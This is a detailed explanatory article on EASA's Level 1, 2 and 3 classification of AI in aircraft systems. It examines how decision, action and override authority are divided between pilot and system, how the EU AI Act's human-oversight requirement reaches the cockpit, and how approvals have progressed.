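# Level 1 and Level 2 AI in aircraft systems: who implements decisions and how pilots keep the power to override

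## How aviation regulators came to sort AI by its relation to the pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts EU aviation safety rules, classifies artificial intelligence (AI) by its relation to the person using it. At Level 1, the AI informs or advises, and the human decides. At Level 2, the AI can select and carry out actions, while the human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the human has a limited real-time role or none. On the flight deck, the human is normally the pilot, and an override is any pilot intervention that prevents, stops, reverses or replaces an action of the system.

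The scheme is recent and is not yet law. EASA published its first guidance on Level 1 in 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in 2024. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet answered public comments on its first proposed AI rules. Cockpit automation is much older, and the equipment that pilots already supervise makes the levels easier to understand.

### The automation pilots already supervise

An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to hold the heading, altitude, rate of climb or path down to a runway that the crew has selected. A flight director computes much the same guidance but shows it as command bars on the pilot's main display, which the pilot follows by moving the controls by hand. Before departure, the crew loads the flight management system with the route, the aircraft's weight and the expected winds. In flight, this system computes a path and speeds, which the autopilot or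 flight director follows when the crew selects the modes that use them.

If pilots are using only the flight director, a wrong turn command has no effect until one of them follows it. If the autopilot is engaged, the same command starts the aircraft turning, and a pilot has to notice and intervene. EASA separates Level 1 from Level 2 AI in roughly the same way.

Airline crews divide the work between two roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by directing the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the instruments, usually handles the radio, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. Pilots commonly swap roles between flights, and the captain stays in command in either role. When the autopilot is on, the pilot flying also mostly monitors the automation.

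Nearly all of this equipment runs conventional software, as do the protections that keep some aircraft within limits of speed, bank or angle of attack. These systems have no EASA AI level. But most of what is known about how pilots stop a machine and take over from it comes from accidents, incident reports and simulator studies involving these systems. That evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the pilot's task is similar.

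### From written code to learned models

Programmers write conventional avionics software rule by rule, and certification relies on that. Developers must connect each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. They must also show what the software does with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. Engineers instead train a machine-learning model on a large collection of data, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The regulator then has to judge the data and the training method as well as the finished software.

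The best-documented cockpit case is PilotEye, a traffic-detection system from the Swiss company Daedalean. A camera feeds a neural network, which picks out gliders, birds, parachutes and other hazards and alerts the pilot. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, a profile by the American pilots' association AOPA, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says the network has millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace how each affects the output, and no lines of code to check against requirements. He adds that Daedalean freezes the network after training, so it does not learn in flight and always gives the same output for the same input.

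A network with fixed parameters gives the same output whenever it processes the same image, which helps engineers test it. But pilots rarely encounter the same image twice, and the fixed parameters don't let them foresee how the network will treat a new one. AOPA therefore goes too far in concluding from this repeatability that the system is always predictable.

Engineers cannot determine the limits of a learned model by reading its code, so EASA asks the company seeking approval to declare an operational domain, the set of conditions under which it has designed the system to work as intended. These can include weather, light, location and the state of the aircraft. According to AOPA, PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but its performance falls as visibility worsens, so a declared domain has to set a limit on how poor visibility can be. The limit also matters to pilots,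 because a pilot who does not know that the aircraft has crossed it has no particular reason to distrust the system's next output.

A second concept, the assurance level, sets how rigorous development must be. Engineers assign each item a level based on what would happen if its function failed or misled the crew. The levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more verification and more independence between those who build and those who check. For now, EASA also limits the level that a machine-learned component may have.

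In an early product plan, Daedalean tied this scale to the pilot's role. The company intended to certify traffic detection and visual landing guidance at level C as aids to the pilot, with a later upgrade to level B for direct control of the aircraft in an emergency landing. When the system controls the aircraft directly, a wrong output can reach the controls without a pilot judging it first.

### Three levels, and why the human defines them

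| Level | What the AI does | What the pilot does | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Supports the pilot's perception, analysis or choice | Decides and acts | A camera system that points out nearby traffic |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | Oversees, and can override at any time | An auto-taxi system that moves the aircraft along the ground and reacts to obstacles |
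| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | Intervenes only in safety cases after an alert, or not at all | A hypothetical system that flies the aircraft while a remote pilot can step in only after an alert |

Levels 1 and 2 are each subdivided by the kind of help the system gives and by who has the authority to decide. The scale has also gained a Level 0, which EASA (2026) lists in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 covers AI that gathers or analyses information but has no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making.

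The auto-taxi example comes from EASA's use cases. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* describes what appears to be this system. The system detects obstacles in its path with a laser-ranging sensor and reacts to them, while the flight crew monitors it and can override or disconnect it.

EASA's definition of AI has become so broad that sorting systems by technique would not show whether a pilot will get the chance to stop a wrong action. The definition in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), taken from the European Commission's proposed AI law, covers any technology that, for objectives set by humans, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It includes neural networks, expert systems built from hand-written rules, and ordinary regression analysis.

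European policy was moving in the same direction. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in June 2018, and in 2019 the group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is human agency and oversight. EASA adopted that approach for aviation, although the guidelines are not binding.

EASA's levels classify AI by its relation to the pilot, not by how much harm it could do. A Level 2 system that tuned radios could do less harm than a Level 1 system that guided a landing, so EASA also needs assurance levels. Nor does a system's level establish that the pilot can fill the role expected at that level. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it asks authorities to check whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

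### The documents and their legal weight

In October 2018, EASA formed an internal AI task force whose work led to the AI Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's own activity. Its second version, published in May 2023, carries a disclaimer that it is for information only.

EASA's concept papers came next. The first, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, was released in December 2021 to give applicants an early view of what EASA might expect and to lay a base for the higher levels. A draft that added Level 2 followed in February 2023. The finished version, Issue 02, appeared on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

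EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) is 283 pages long. According to its foreword, it offers usable objectives but not definitive or detailed guidance. It covers only machine learning, including deep learning.

Although such a paper has no general legal force, its objectives can still become conditions of approval for one aircraft or piece of equipment. EASA says it may refer to the material in a certification review item, a document that records how EASA and an applicant will handle a particular issue on one project. By 2023 the agency was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements it sets for a product when the existing specifications do not cover a novel feature.

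General rules are the business of a rulemaking task numbered RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the starting point and divide the work into four parts:

- a framework that answers the EU's AI Act;
- generic means of compliance and guidance to go with it;
- changes to the rules of the aviation domains that the Act names;
- changes to the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes.

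The regulations due for amendment include those on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew licensing.

EASA published the first product, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains draft detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Bailey writes in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the notice mainly covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that it deals with data-driven AI used for assistance and for human-AI teaming. These two uses correspond to Levels 1 and 2.

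EASA took comments on the proposal until 10 March 2026, according to its comment-response tool. Six months later it had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA issues specifications and means of compliance of this kind by its own decision, and even after adoption an applicant may propose another way of complying. Changes to the regulations, by contrast, have to go through the European Commission.

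A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, but the comment tool did not list it in late July, and AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September. It will probably affect pilots more than the first proposal, because the regulations for each branch contain the rules on cockpit equipment, crew procedures and licences.

The exploratory work has since moved on to Level 3. On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) called this draft the last concept paper planned in the roadmap. It covers operations in which the human end user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. EASA still called the document "Proposed Issue 03" in its September conference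 paper, so Issue 02 remained the latest finished version.

Adding symbolic AI could blur the now fairly clear boundary between cockpit systems that get an AI level and those that don't. Under Issue 02, a system without a learned component gets no level. If EASA keeps the wider scope in the final Issue 03, some systems built from written rules could get one.

### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

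The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 (Chapter III, Section 2) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which in aviation means the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence or to miss what the automation did not report. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, and able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

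That last requirement, a stop control, suits a factory robot better than an aircraft. An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight, so if the crew switches off the system that is flying it, someone else has to fly. In flight, a stop control meets the purpose of Article 14 only if the pilot can take over.

Article 14 of the AI Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2018/1139), the legal basis for EASA's work. When the Commission adopts further aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 14. EASA described this mechanism while the Act was still a proposal, and expected it to affect rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. A company that builds a cockpit system would therefore encounter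 the substance of Article 14 in aviation rules.

The phrase "take into account" leaves room for adaptation, which EASA has started to use. The agency presents its 2025 proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2, meant to support the use of AI in the domains that Article 108 identifies. Article 14 could be applied to the cockpit through aviation rules, but no such rule was finished in September 2026. The proposal had not been adopted, and its successor had not been published.

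### The American approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's counterpart in the United States, published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in 2024. Like EASA's roadmaps, it is a plan and creates no requirements. It organises the subject differently, by separating learned AI, which developers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. AOPA notes that PilotEye counts as learned AI.

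The FAA roadmap also warns against personifying AI, arguing that responsibility belongs to people. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" fits poorly with that warning. The two agencies can agree on how to test a frozen neural network and still disagree on whether to call it a crew member.

Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, compared policy in the United States, the European Union and China, and judged that American AI legislation lagged behind European legislation. They describe Level 2 as a machine monitoring a human who performs a function, but in EASA's current scheme the AI performs the function and the human oversees it.

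The FAA and EASA are already cooperating in practice, though they do not yet have common rules. According to AIN (2025), they are working on the same Daedalean products, each validating the other's approval. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the two agencies also agreed to streamline approvals of advanced technologies and to speed up the integration of automated flight-deck technologies. That agreement concerns automation in general and sets no AI standard.

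### Approvals to date

Forecasts of the first approval have slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's early plan was to have its traffic detection certified in 2023. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, said that the agency's framework made a Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) named the likely first applications as runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* attributes to Soudain a later estimate of early 2026 for a traffic-detection system. The note is a thin source, but the date is consistent with the repeated delays.

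In the second half of 2025, AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. By then, PilotEye had passed two of the four audits that authorities use to monitor a software project. The first two normally cover planning and development. The third, which began in summer 2025, normally examines verification, where a learned model differs most from established practice.

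Daedalean was also seeking EASA approval to install a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. AIN (2025) reported that both authorities were willing to treat the process as a test case. News came in August 2025 that Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned flight systems.

No Level 1 or Level 2 airborne approval was publicly known by September 2026. EASA's conference paper of that month describes assistance to aircrew as an application industry is already exploring, and it names no certified product. The omission is weak evidence that none exists, because this is a policy paper and an approval for a small aircraft could attract little attention. Still, EASA would probably have mentioned a first certification of this kind to other regulators.

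New candidate systems remain advisory. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps a crew organise information and compare options. AVweb quoted the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." By that description, the product would be Level 1. Issue 02's worked examples for Level 2 are the auto-taxi system, which EASA studied with Boeing, and a virtual case called Proxima, in which a pilot and an AI work as a team.

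## Who decides, who acts and who holds authority

A company that wants approval for a cockpit system that uses machine learning has to propose an AI level for it and justify the choice. Under the method in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, the company describes what the pilot and the system each do, then compares that description with a table of definitions to arrive at a single level between 1A and 3B. Most of the boundaries between levels are reasonably clear. The boundary between Level 1B, where the system helps the pilot choose, and Level 2A, where it acts, is less clear because EASA gives two different answers on whether a Level 1 system may carry out an action.

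### Four functions a machine can take over

EASA builds its test on a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They described human information processing in four stages and argued that engineers can automate an equivalent function for each one:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data, as when a camera records the view ahead.
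- Information analysis covers working memory and inference, such as estimating whether another aircraft is on a converging path.
- Decision-making is the selection of one alternative from several, for example climbing instead of turning.
- Action implementation is the execution of that choice, such as moving the controls.

Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A traffic-warning system might find and track other aircraft on its own but leave the pilot to choose and fly an evasive turn.

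In 2019, the HARVIS research project added a distinction between automation that supports a person performing a function and automation that performs the function itself. For example, a display that ranks three diversion airports supports a decision, while a system that picks one of them and reprogrammes the route makes the decision. EASA kept this distinction and further divided the automatic functions by how closely a human oversees them.

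### How closely the pilot oversees the system

By authority, EASA means the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the team. It uses four terms for the ways in which a person and a system can divide that authority:

- Directed: the pilot can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The pilot has full authority.
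- Supervised: the pilot can still monitor actively and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions "in a relative independence". Both keep a shared picture of the situation, and the pilot has partial authority.
- Safeguarded: the human oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. Authority is limited, although the human may return to partial or full authority if the planned operation provides for that.
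- Non-supervised: the operation has no end user, so nobody can override the system.

When a system's operation changes from directed to supervised, the pilot loses the chance to check every decision. For example, if a directed system manages speed during a descent, the pilot can compare each new target speed with the plan. Under supervision, the system might choose some targets that the pilot never reviews, although the pilot can still take back control of the throttles.

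EASA credits the pilot with full authority at Level 2A, even though the system can make some decisions without the pilot's approval. In one of EASA's examples, the system decides at decision height to continue an automatic landing. Decision height is the point on an instrument approach by which the pilot must see enough of the runway environment to continue. The pilot can still go around, meaning abandon the approach and climb away. But the system has not waited for approval, so by EASA's own definition it has exercised some authority. "Full" authority must therefore mean that the pilot can check and reverse everything, not that the system never decides alone.

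EASA also does not require the pilot to cross-check before the system acts, so a pilot with full authority may be correcting an action that has already begun.

### The levels and their boundaries

The functions and the oversight terms combine into six levels.

| Level | EASA's name | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports information acquisition or information analysis | Full |
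| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

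EASA has in effect joined two scales. Levels 1A and 1B differ in the function the system supports. Levels 2A to 3B all combine decision and action, and they differ in how much oversight the human has. The authority column does not distinguish 1B from 2A, where the scales meet, because the pilot has full authority at both levels. The table also lacks a separate row for a system that only carries out the pilot's decisions, although action implementation is a separate function in the 2000 model.

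EASA classes a system as 1A if it only augments the information the pilot sees, for example by sorting incoming messages or predicting where something will be, and as 1B if it helps the pilot choose among courses of action. A system that offers alternatives is 1B even if it shows only some of the possible ones. That rule is generous, since a pilot choosing from a short list may never think of an option the system left out.

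Task allocation helps to separate 2A from 2B. EASA distinguishes a system's allocation scheme, which is the full set of tasks it could ever receive, from its allocation pattern, which is the set of tasks it holds at a given moment. A system that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's altitude setting. In cruise it might handle only speed, and in the initial climb it might also handle flaps and attitude. The scheme is fixed at both levels. At 2A the designers also fix the pattern in advance, while at 2B the pilot and the system can change it in real time. A 2A system can presumably still do different tasks in climb and cruise if the designers planned the change.

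A 2A system helps the pilot achieve the pilot's own goal and reports its decisions and actions, whereas a 2B system shares a goal with the pilot, so the two need to communicate and share situation awareness. EASA says a machine has only a "situation representation" but uses the human term, "situation awareness", for ease of reading. Its example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot in natural language in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

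Between 2B and 3A, the human loses the general ability to intervene, which EASA calls a strong prerequisite for both 2A and 2B. At 3A, a person can override the system only where safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. In Issue 02, the only difference between 3A and 3B is whether an end user is present in the operation.

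EASA's February 2023 draft of Issue 02 called all of Level 2 "human-machine collaboration" and Level 3 the "more autonomous machine". In the final version, collaboration means only Level 2B, so a source that describes a system as collaborative may be using the older, wider sense.

### From a product description to a level

The applicant has a good deal to write down before opening the table. EASA sets out the work roughly in this order:

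1. List the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training, and state whether each will cooperate with the system, collaborate with it or do neither.
2. For each user, identify the goals and the high-level tasks that involve the system.
3. Decide what counts as the system.
4. Write a concept of operations. This document divides the high-level tasks between user and system, explains how they interact, and sets the conditions for use. Its scenarios have to include degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected.
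5. Break the system's functions down to individual items and find the ones that contain a learned model.
6. Choose a level and justify it.

A high-level task is a cluster of tasks at the highest level at which the human and the system interact. EASA gives the example of "descend the aircraft", which is part of the broader goal of managing the flight profile and includes smaller tasks such as adjusting the throttle.

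EASA wants the applicant to classify an AI system by its role in the high-level task, because classifying smaller functions separately gives misleading results. For example, a camera-based traffic detector has to determine which patches of an image are aircraft. Taken alone, that function is automatic and unsupervised, which would suggest Level 3B, an error EASA describes as over-classifying. No pilot is supposed to supervise individual image patches. In the high-level task of avoiding other aircraft, the detector supports the pilot's perception, so the system belongs at Level 1A.

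The applicant also leaves out tasks that only the human performs and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning. If several levels remain because the system has several functions or learned components, the highest level applies to the whole system. When in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

An EASA AI level reflects the highest capability that the system offers and stays fixed in operation, whereas on many automation scales the level can change with the phase of flight or after a failure. For example, a landing system based on machine learning that can either display guidance or land the aircraft automatically under the pilot's direction is at Level 2A, even when the pilot uses only the display.

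A static level suits certification because it helps determine which EASA objectives the developer has to meet, and the developer has to do so before anyone knows which mode a pilot will select. It is much less useful to the pilot, who cannot tell from a 2A classification whether the equipment is currently steering the aircraft.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four automation categories and assigns them by task. The FAA argues that any discussion of automation has to define which tasks are automated and to what extent. A task's category is a significant factor in how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. An aircraft could presumably have several categories, whereas EASA gives each AI-based system one level. The FAA's categories also cover automation in general, so a conventional autopilot could have an FAA category but no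 EASA AI level.

### Whether a Level 1 system may act

EASA writes in its overview of the levels that at Level 1 "all actions are implemented by the end user". Its definition of Level 1B similarly leaves the selected action to the end user when the system supports a decision.

A note immediately after that definition contradicts it. In it, EASA accepts that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically if its concept of operations provides for that, and calls this "not relevant to the AI Level classification".

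Level 2A covers systems that decide automatically, but EASA also includes systems that automatically carry out a course of actions after the end user has made the decision. EASA's example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for approach, which would normally mean extending the flaps and landing gear and setting speeds. An arrangement in which the pilot decides and the system acts can therefore be Level 1 under the note but is Level 2 under the description of 2A.

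Neither the question of who decides nor a literal reading of the overview is enough to classify a system. If only the decision mattered, any system that left it to the pilot would be at 1B, whatever happened afterwards. That fits the note, but it would also move the approach-configuration assistant down to 1B, and EASA clearly places it higher. If the overview were taken literally, any automatic execution would mean Level 2, and the note would have no purpose.

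EASA's definition of a system may explain part of the confusion. An AI-based system has several subsystems. Most can be conventional, but at least one contains a learned model. If a learned model suggests a radio frequency, the pilot accepts it, and ordinary radio equipment tunes to it, the AI-based system as a whole has acted automatically, but its learned part has only made a suggestion. The note makes sense for this case, but it still doesn't distinguish the radio from the approach-configuration assistant, because ordinary motors would move the flaps there too.

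The two examples seem to differ in how much is left to decide after the pilot's decision. When the pilot accepts a frequency, the action is completely specified. A pilot who tells an assistant to configure the aircraft for approach has set the goal but not necessarily the details. The assistant may still have to determine when the aircraft is slow enough for the next flap setting, or what to do if air traffic control asks for a higher speed. Someone has to monitor the assistant because it is then making smaller decisions that the pilot has not reviewed.

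This test is an inference from two examples, and EASA has not written it down as a rule. It does give sensible results in the clear cases:

- If the pilot chooses and then acts by hand, the system is at 1B.
- If the pilot approves one fully specified action and the equipment performs it, 1B is defensible under the note.
- If the pilot approves an aim and the system works out the steps, the system is at 2A.
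- If the system chooses and acts while the pilot can check and intervene, it is at least at 2A.

Other cases will be harder to classify. A system might propose a new route around a storm, show it on a map, and have the aircraft fly it once the pilot presses "accept". The pilot has seen the route, but may not have seen the speeds or the timing of the turns. Since EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, this system should probably be classified as Level 2A.

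The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A matters for the same reason as the one between a flight director and an autopilot. When the pilot is inattentive, an error tends to go no further at 1B but takes effect at 2A. However, if a pilot at 1B accepts suggestions without checking them, a single press of "accept" can send a wrong choice directly to the aircraft's equipment, and the formal difference between the levels then offers very little protection.

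### One approach at five levels

Approach and landing show the differences between levels well because almost any level of AI could be used for them. EASA uses landing as an example of Level 2A, and its definitions imply what landing would look like at the other levels. The table assumes an instrument approach in low cloud.

| Level | What the system does | Who decides whether to land | How the human can intervene |
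|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Finds the runway in a camera image and shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path | The pilot | The pilot ignores the display and flies by other instruments |
| 1B | Compares landing, going around and diverting, and recommends one | The pilot | The pilot rejects the recommendation |
| 2A | Configures the aircraft on the pilot's instruction, or decides at decision height to continue and lands automatically | The pilot or the system | The pilot can check each decision and go around at any point |
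| 2B | Shares the approach with the pilot, takes some decisions itself and proposes a new division of tasks when the wind changes | Either, within the agreed division | The pilot can intervene in every action but may not have reviewed every decision |
| 3A | Lands the aircraft while a remote operator oversees it | The system | The operator can override selected decisions after an alert |

Level 2A covers two different jobs for the pilot. If the pilot has decided to land and the system configures the aircraft, the pilot knows what should happen next and can watch for deviations. If the system decides at decision height, the pilot has to judge whether the decision is right, which requires an independent view of the runway, the weather and the state of the aircraft a few seconds before touchdown. EASA's scheme gives both systems the same level and treats the pilot as having full authority over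 each, so the level alone is a poor guide to how demanding the oversight will be.

At Level 2B, unlike Level 2A, the pilot can't assume that the system's tasks are the ones the manual lists for that phase of flight, because the pilot and the system may have reallocated them a minute earlier. The visible change in the cockpit might be small, since the same flaps and throttles move at both levels.

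The step to 3A changes the human's position most. At 2A or 2B, a pilot on the flight deck who dislikes the look of an approach can go around without any alert. At 3A, an operator with the same misgivings may be unable to act on them unless the system issues an alert. Adding more alerts would not bring the system back to Level 2, because EASA requires that a Level 2 user be able to intervene in every decision or action, not only those the system reports as unsafe.

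### Radio frequencies, visual landing guidance and auto-taxi

EASA's cockpit use cases fall at different levels, and the simplest involves the radio. A learned system suggests the next frequency, and the pilot either validates or amends it. EASA uses this to illustrate Level 1B, reasoning that a choice between two alternatives is enough to count as decision-making. A system using the same learned model would move to Level 2A if it changed the frequency itself and left the pilot to notice and change it back, because it would then be selecting and carrying out an action.

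The visual landing guidance case comes from CoDANN, a project EASA ran with Daedalean. EASA had already included this case and the radio case in its December 2021 guidance, which covered only Level 1, so it treated visual landing guidance as assistance from the start. Whether such a system is 1A or 1B depends on its output. Showing the aircraft's position relative to the runway and the correct descent path augments the pilot's information, which is 1A. A system that recommends a particular runway or advises the pilot to go around is 1B, because it supports a choice among courses of action.

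Connecting the guidance to an autopilot makes the level harder to determine. The learned part would still produce only position and path information, and a conventional autopilot would fly the aircraft. An error by the learned model could then reach the controls without a pilot judging it first, which is what makes Level 2 oversight necessary. A company might still argue that its product remains at Level 1, since the applicant leaves out tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning. But if the company counts the autopilot as part of the system, the system's full capability clearly includes automatic action. The level could therefore depend on whether the company includes the autopilot. EASA's rule about doubtful cases and the purpose of the scheme both favour Level 2A.

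A system's AI level is not enough to make it approvable. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components below assurance level B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. The advisory landing guidance that Daedalean planned at level C fits within those limits, but its planned level B upgrade for emergency landings does not, even if a pilot could override it throughout. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

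EASA added the auto-taxi use case, developed in partnership with Boeing, to the final Issue 02; it was not in the February 2023 draft. According to the agenda for the agency's AI conference in Cologne in August 2025, four presenters led by Emily Howard described the auto-taxi investigation, named BEACON (EASA, 2025).

The system is Level 2 rather than 1B because it moves the aircraft and reacts to obstacles without waiting for a pilot to choose among options. The flight crew monitors it and can override or disconnect it, which keeps it below Level 3. On that description, it fits 2A better than 2B, since it helps the crew carry out their own plan and the division of work appears to be fixed. To count as 2B, it would need to renegotiate tasks with the crew during the taxi and share an understanding of the situation with them.

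Auto-taxi also shows why EASA tells applicants not to divide a system into parts that are too small. The obstacle detector processes its sensor data with no human involvement, so on its own it would look like Level 3B. The crew can see and stop the braking, which is part of the high-level task of taxiing the aircraft. The level would also stay the same if the crew taxied by hand and used the system only for obstacle warnings, because the system would still have the automatic capability.

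### What the 2025 proposal and draft Issue 03 change

EASA's first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, move classification from a concept paper towards formal specifications. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, listed classification among the notice's main subjects in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, along with the operational domain, risk assessment and human-centred design. No change to the line between Levels 1B and 2A appears in his list, EASA's summary of the notice or Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

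Halldale quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that labelling a system "AI" does not make "a lower level of control or understanding" possible or necessary. Issue 02 does not contradict this at Levels 1 and 2A, where the pilot has full authority. The association's objection has more force at Level 2B, where the pilot's authority is partial by definition.

Proposed Issue 03 changes the ends of the scale more than the middle. It adds Level 0 at the bottom for AI that works in the background, which EASA calls non-decisional information automation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal blog post and therefore a secondary source, describes the draft's opening chapters in detail. According to mefby, the line between Levels 0 and 1 depends entirely on whether an end user is in direct contact with the system.

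Level 0 fills a gap in Issue 02, which has no natural place for a learned model that sorts recorded sensor data in the background. Every level below 3B is defined for systems with an end user, and 3B describes automatic decisions and actions, which such a model does not take. A pilot has nothing to override at Level 0, because the output never reaches anyone as advice or as an action.

The new level leaves the classification of some equipment unclear. For example, a learned model might clean up airspeed readings before they reach a conventional autopilot. The model has no direct contact with the pilot, which suggests Level 0. But its output affects what the autopilot does, and EASA's description of Level 0 excludes any link to decision-making. If EASA read "decision-making" as human decision-making only, a model that directly affects the aircraft's path could be placed at the lowest level.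 Safety would then depend entirely on the model's assurance level, because no pilot could check its output.

The draft's extension to symbolic AI may cover fewer existing cockpit systems than the term suggests. According to mefby, EASA uses the new category for software with a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences, and distinguishes it from traditional programs, in which engineers write every rule into the code and can trace it. If the final version keeps that distinction, a conventional autopilot would still have no AI level.

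For Level 3, the highest level, mefby reports two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring in place of a human. EASA now calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", and mefby reports that the draft reserves "human-AI teaming" for 2B, whereas in Issue 02 the phrase covered both 2A and 2B.

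The contradiction about automatic action at Level 1 seems to remain. mefby describes the draft's boundaries as based on three questions: whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has been given. These questions don't cover who carries out the action, so applied strictly, they would support the note in Issue 02 and allow a Level 1 system to execute the pilot's decision. But EASA's short description of Level 2, from September 2026, refers to a system "performing automatic decisions or actions" under human oversight. The "or" means that an automatic action alone is enough, which would put the same system at Level 2.

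Both versions are summaries, and the final wording of Issue 03 could still settle the question. EASA could add a row to its table for systems that automatically carry out a pilot's decision, or a sentence on how completely the pilot's approval must specify an action for the system to stay at 1B. Until then, a company whose product acts on the pilot's approval has a reason to agree on the level with EASA before designing the displays and controls the pilot will use to oversee the product.

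## What the pilot must be told before, during and after an automatic action

CS 25.1302, EASA's general rule on the equipment that pilots of large aeroplanes use from their seats, dates from 2007. The agency considers it sufficient for the information a Level 1A system gives the pilot. From Level 1B upwards, EASA also expects operational explainability, meaning that the system can give the pilot a clear and timely explanation of how it reached a result.

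### The existing rule on flight-deck equipment

CS 25.1302, which appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, has four parts:

- (a) The flight deck must provide the controls and information that the crew needs for its tasks.
- (b) These must be clear, and the crew must be able to use them as quickly and as often as the task demands. They must also show the crew the effects of its own actions where safety depends on knowing them.
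- (c) Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously in ways that matter to the crew's tasks, and the crew must be able to intervene.
- (d) As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that trained pilots make with it in service.

In the United States, FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) gives guidance on the equivalent American rule and aims to harmonise with EASA's.

EASA's guidance is most specific about automation that the crew supervises. Under this guidance, the displays should show what the crew has entered, what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve, what it will do next and when it changes state. The system should inform the crew if it approaches the limit of its authority or can't perform as selected. In a descent, for example, the pilot should be able to see the selected altitude, the active autopilot mode and whether the autopilot will level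 off.

EASA wants a qualified crew to know what the system is doing and why, but it distinguishes this from the system's internal logic, much of which pilots do not need to know. This distinction works well for a conventional autopilot, because the reason for an action is usually a mode and a target. A learned model that ranks diversion airports has no mode that explains why one airport came first. The pilot still doesn't need to know the model's internal numbers, but does need more explanation than the ranking alone.

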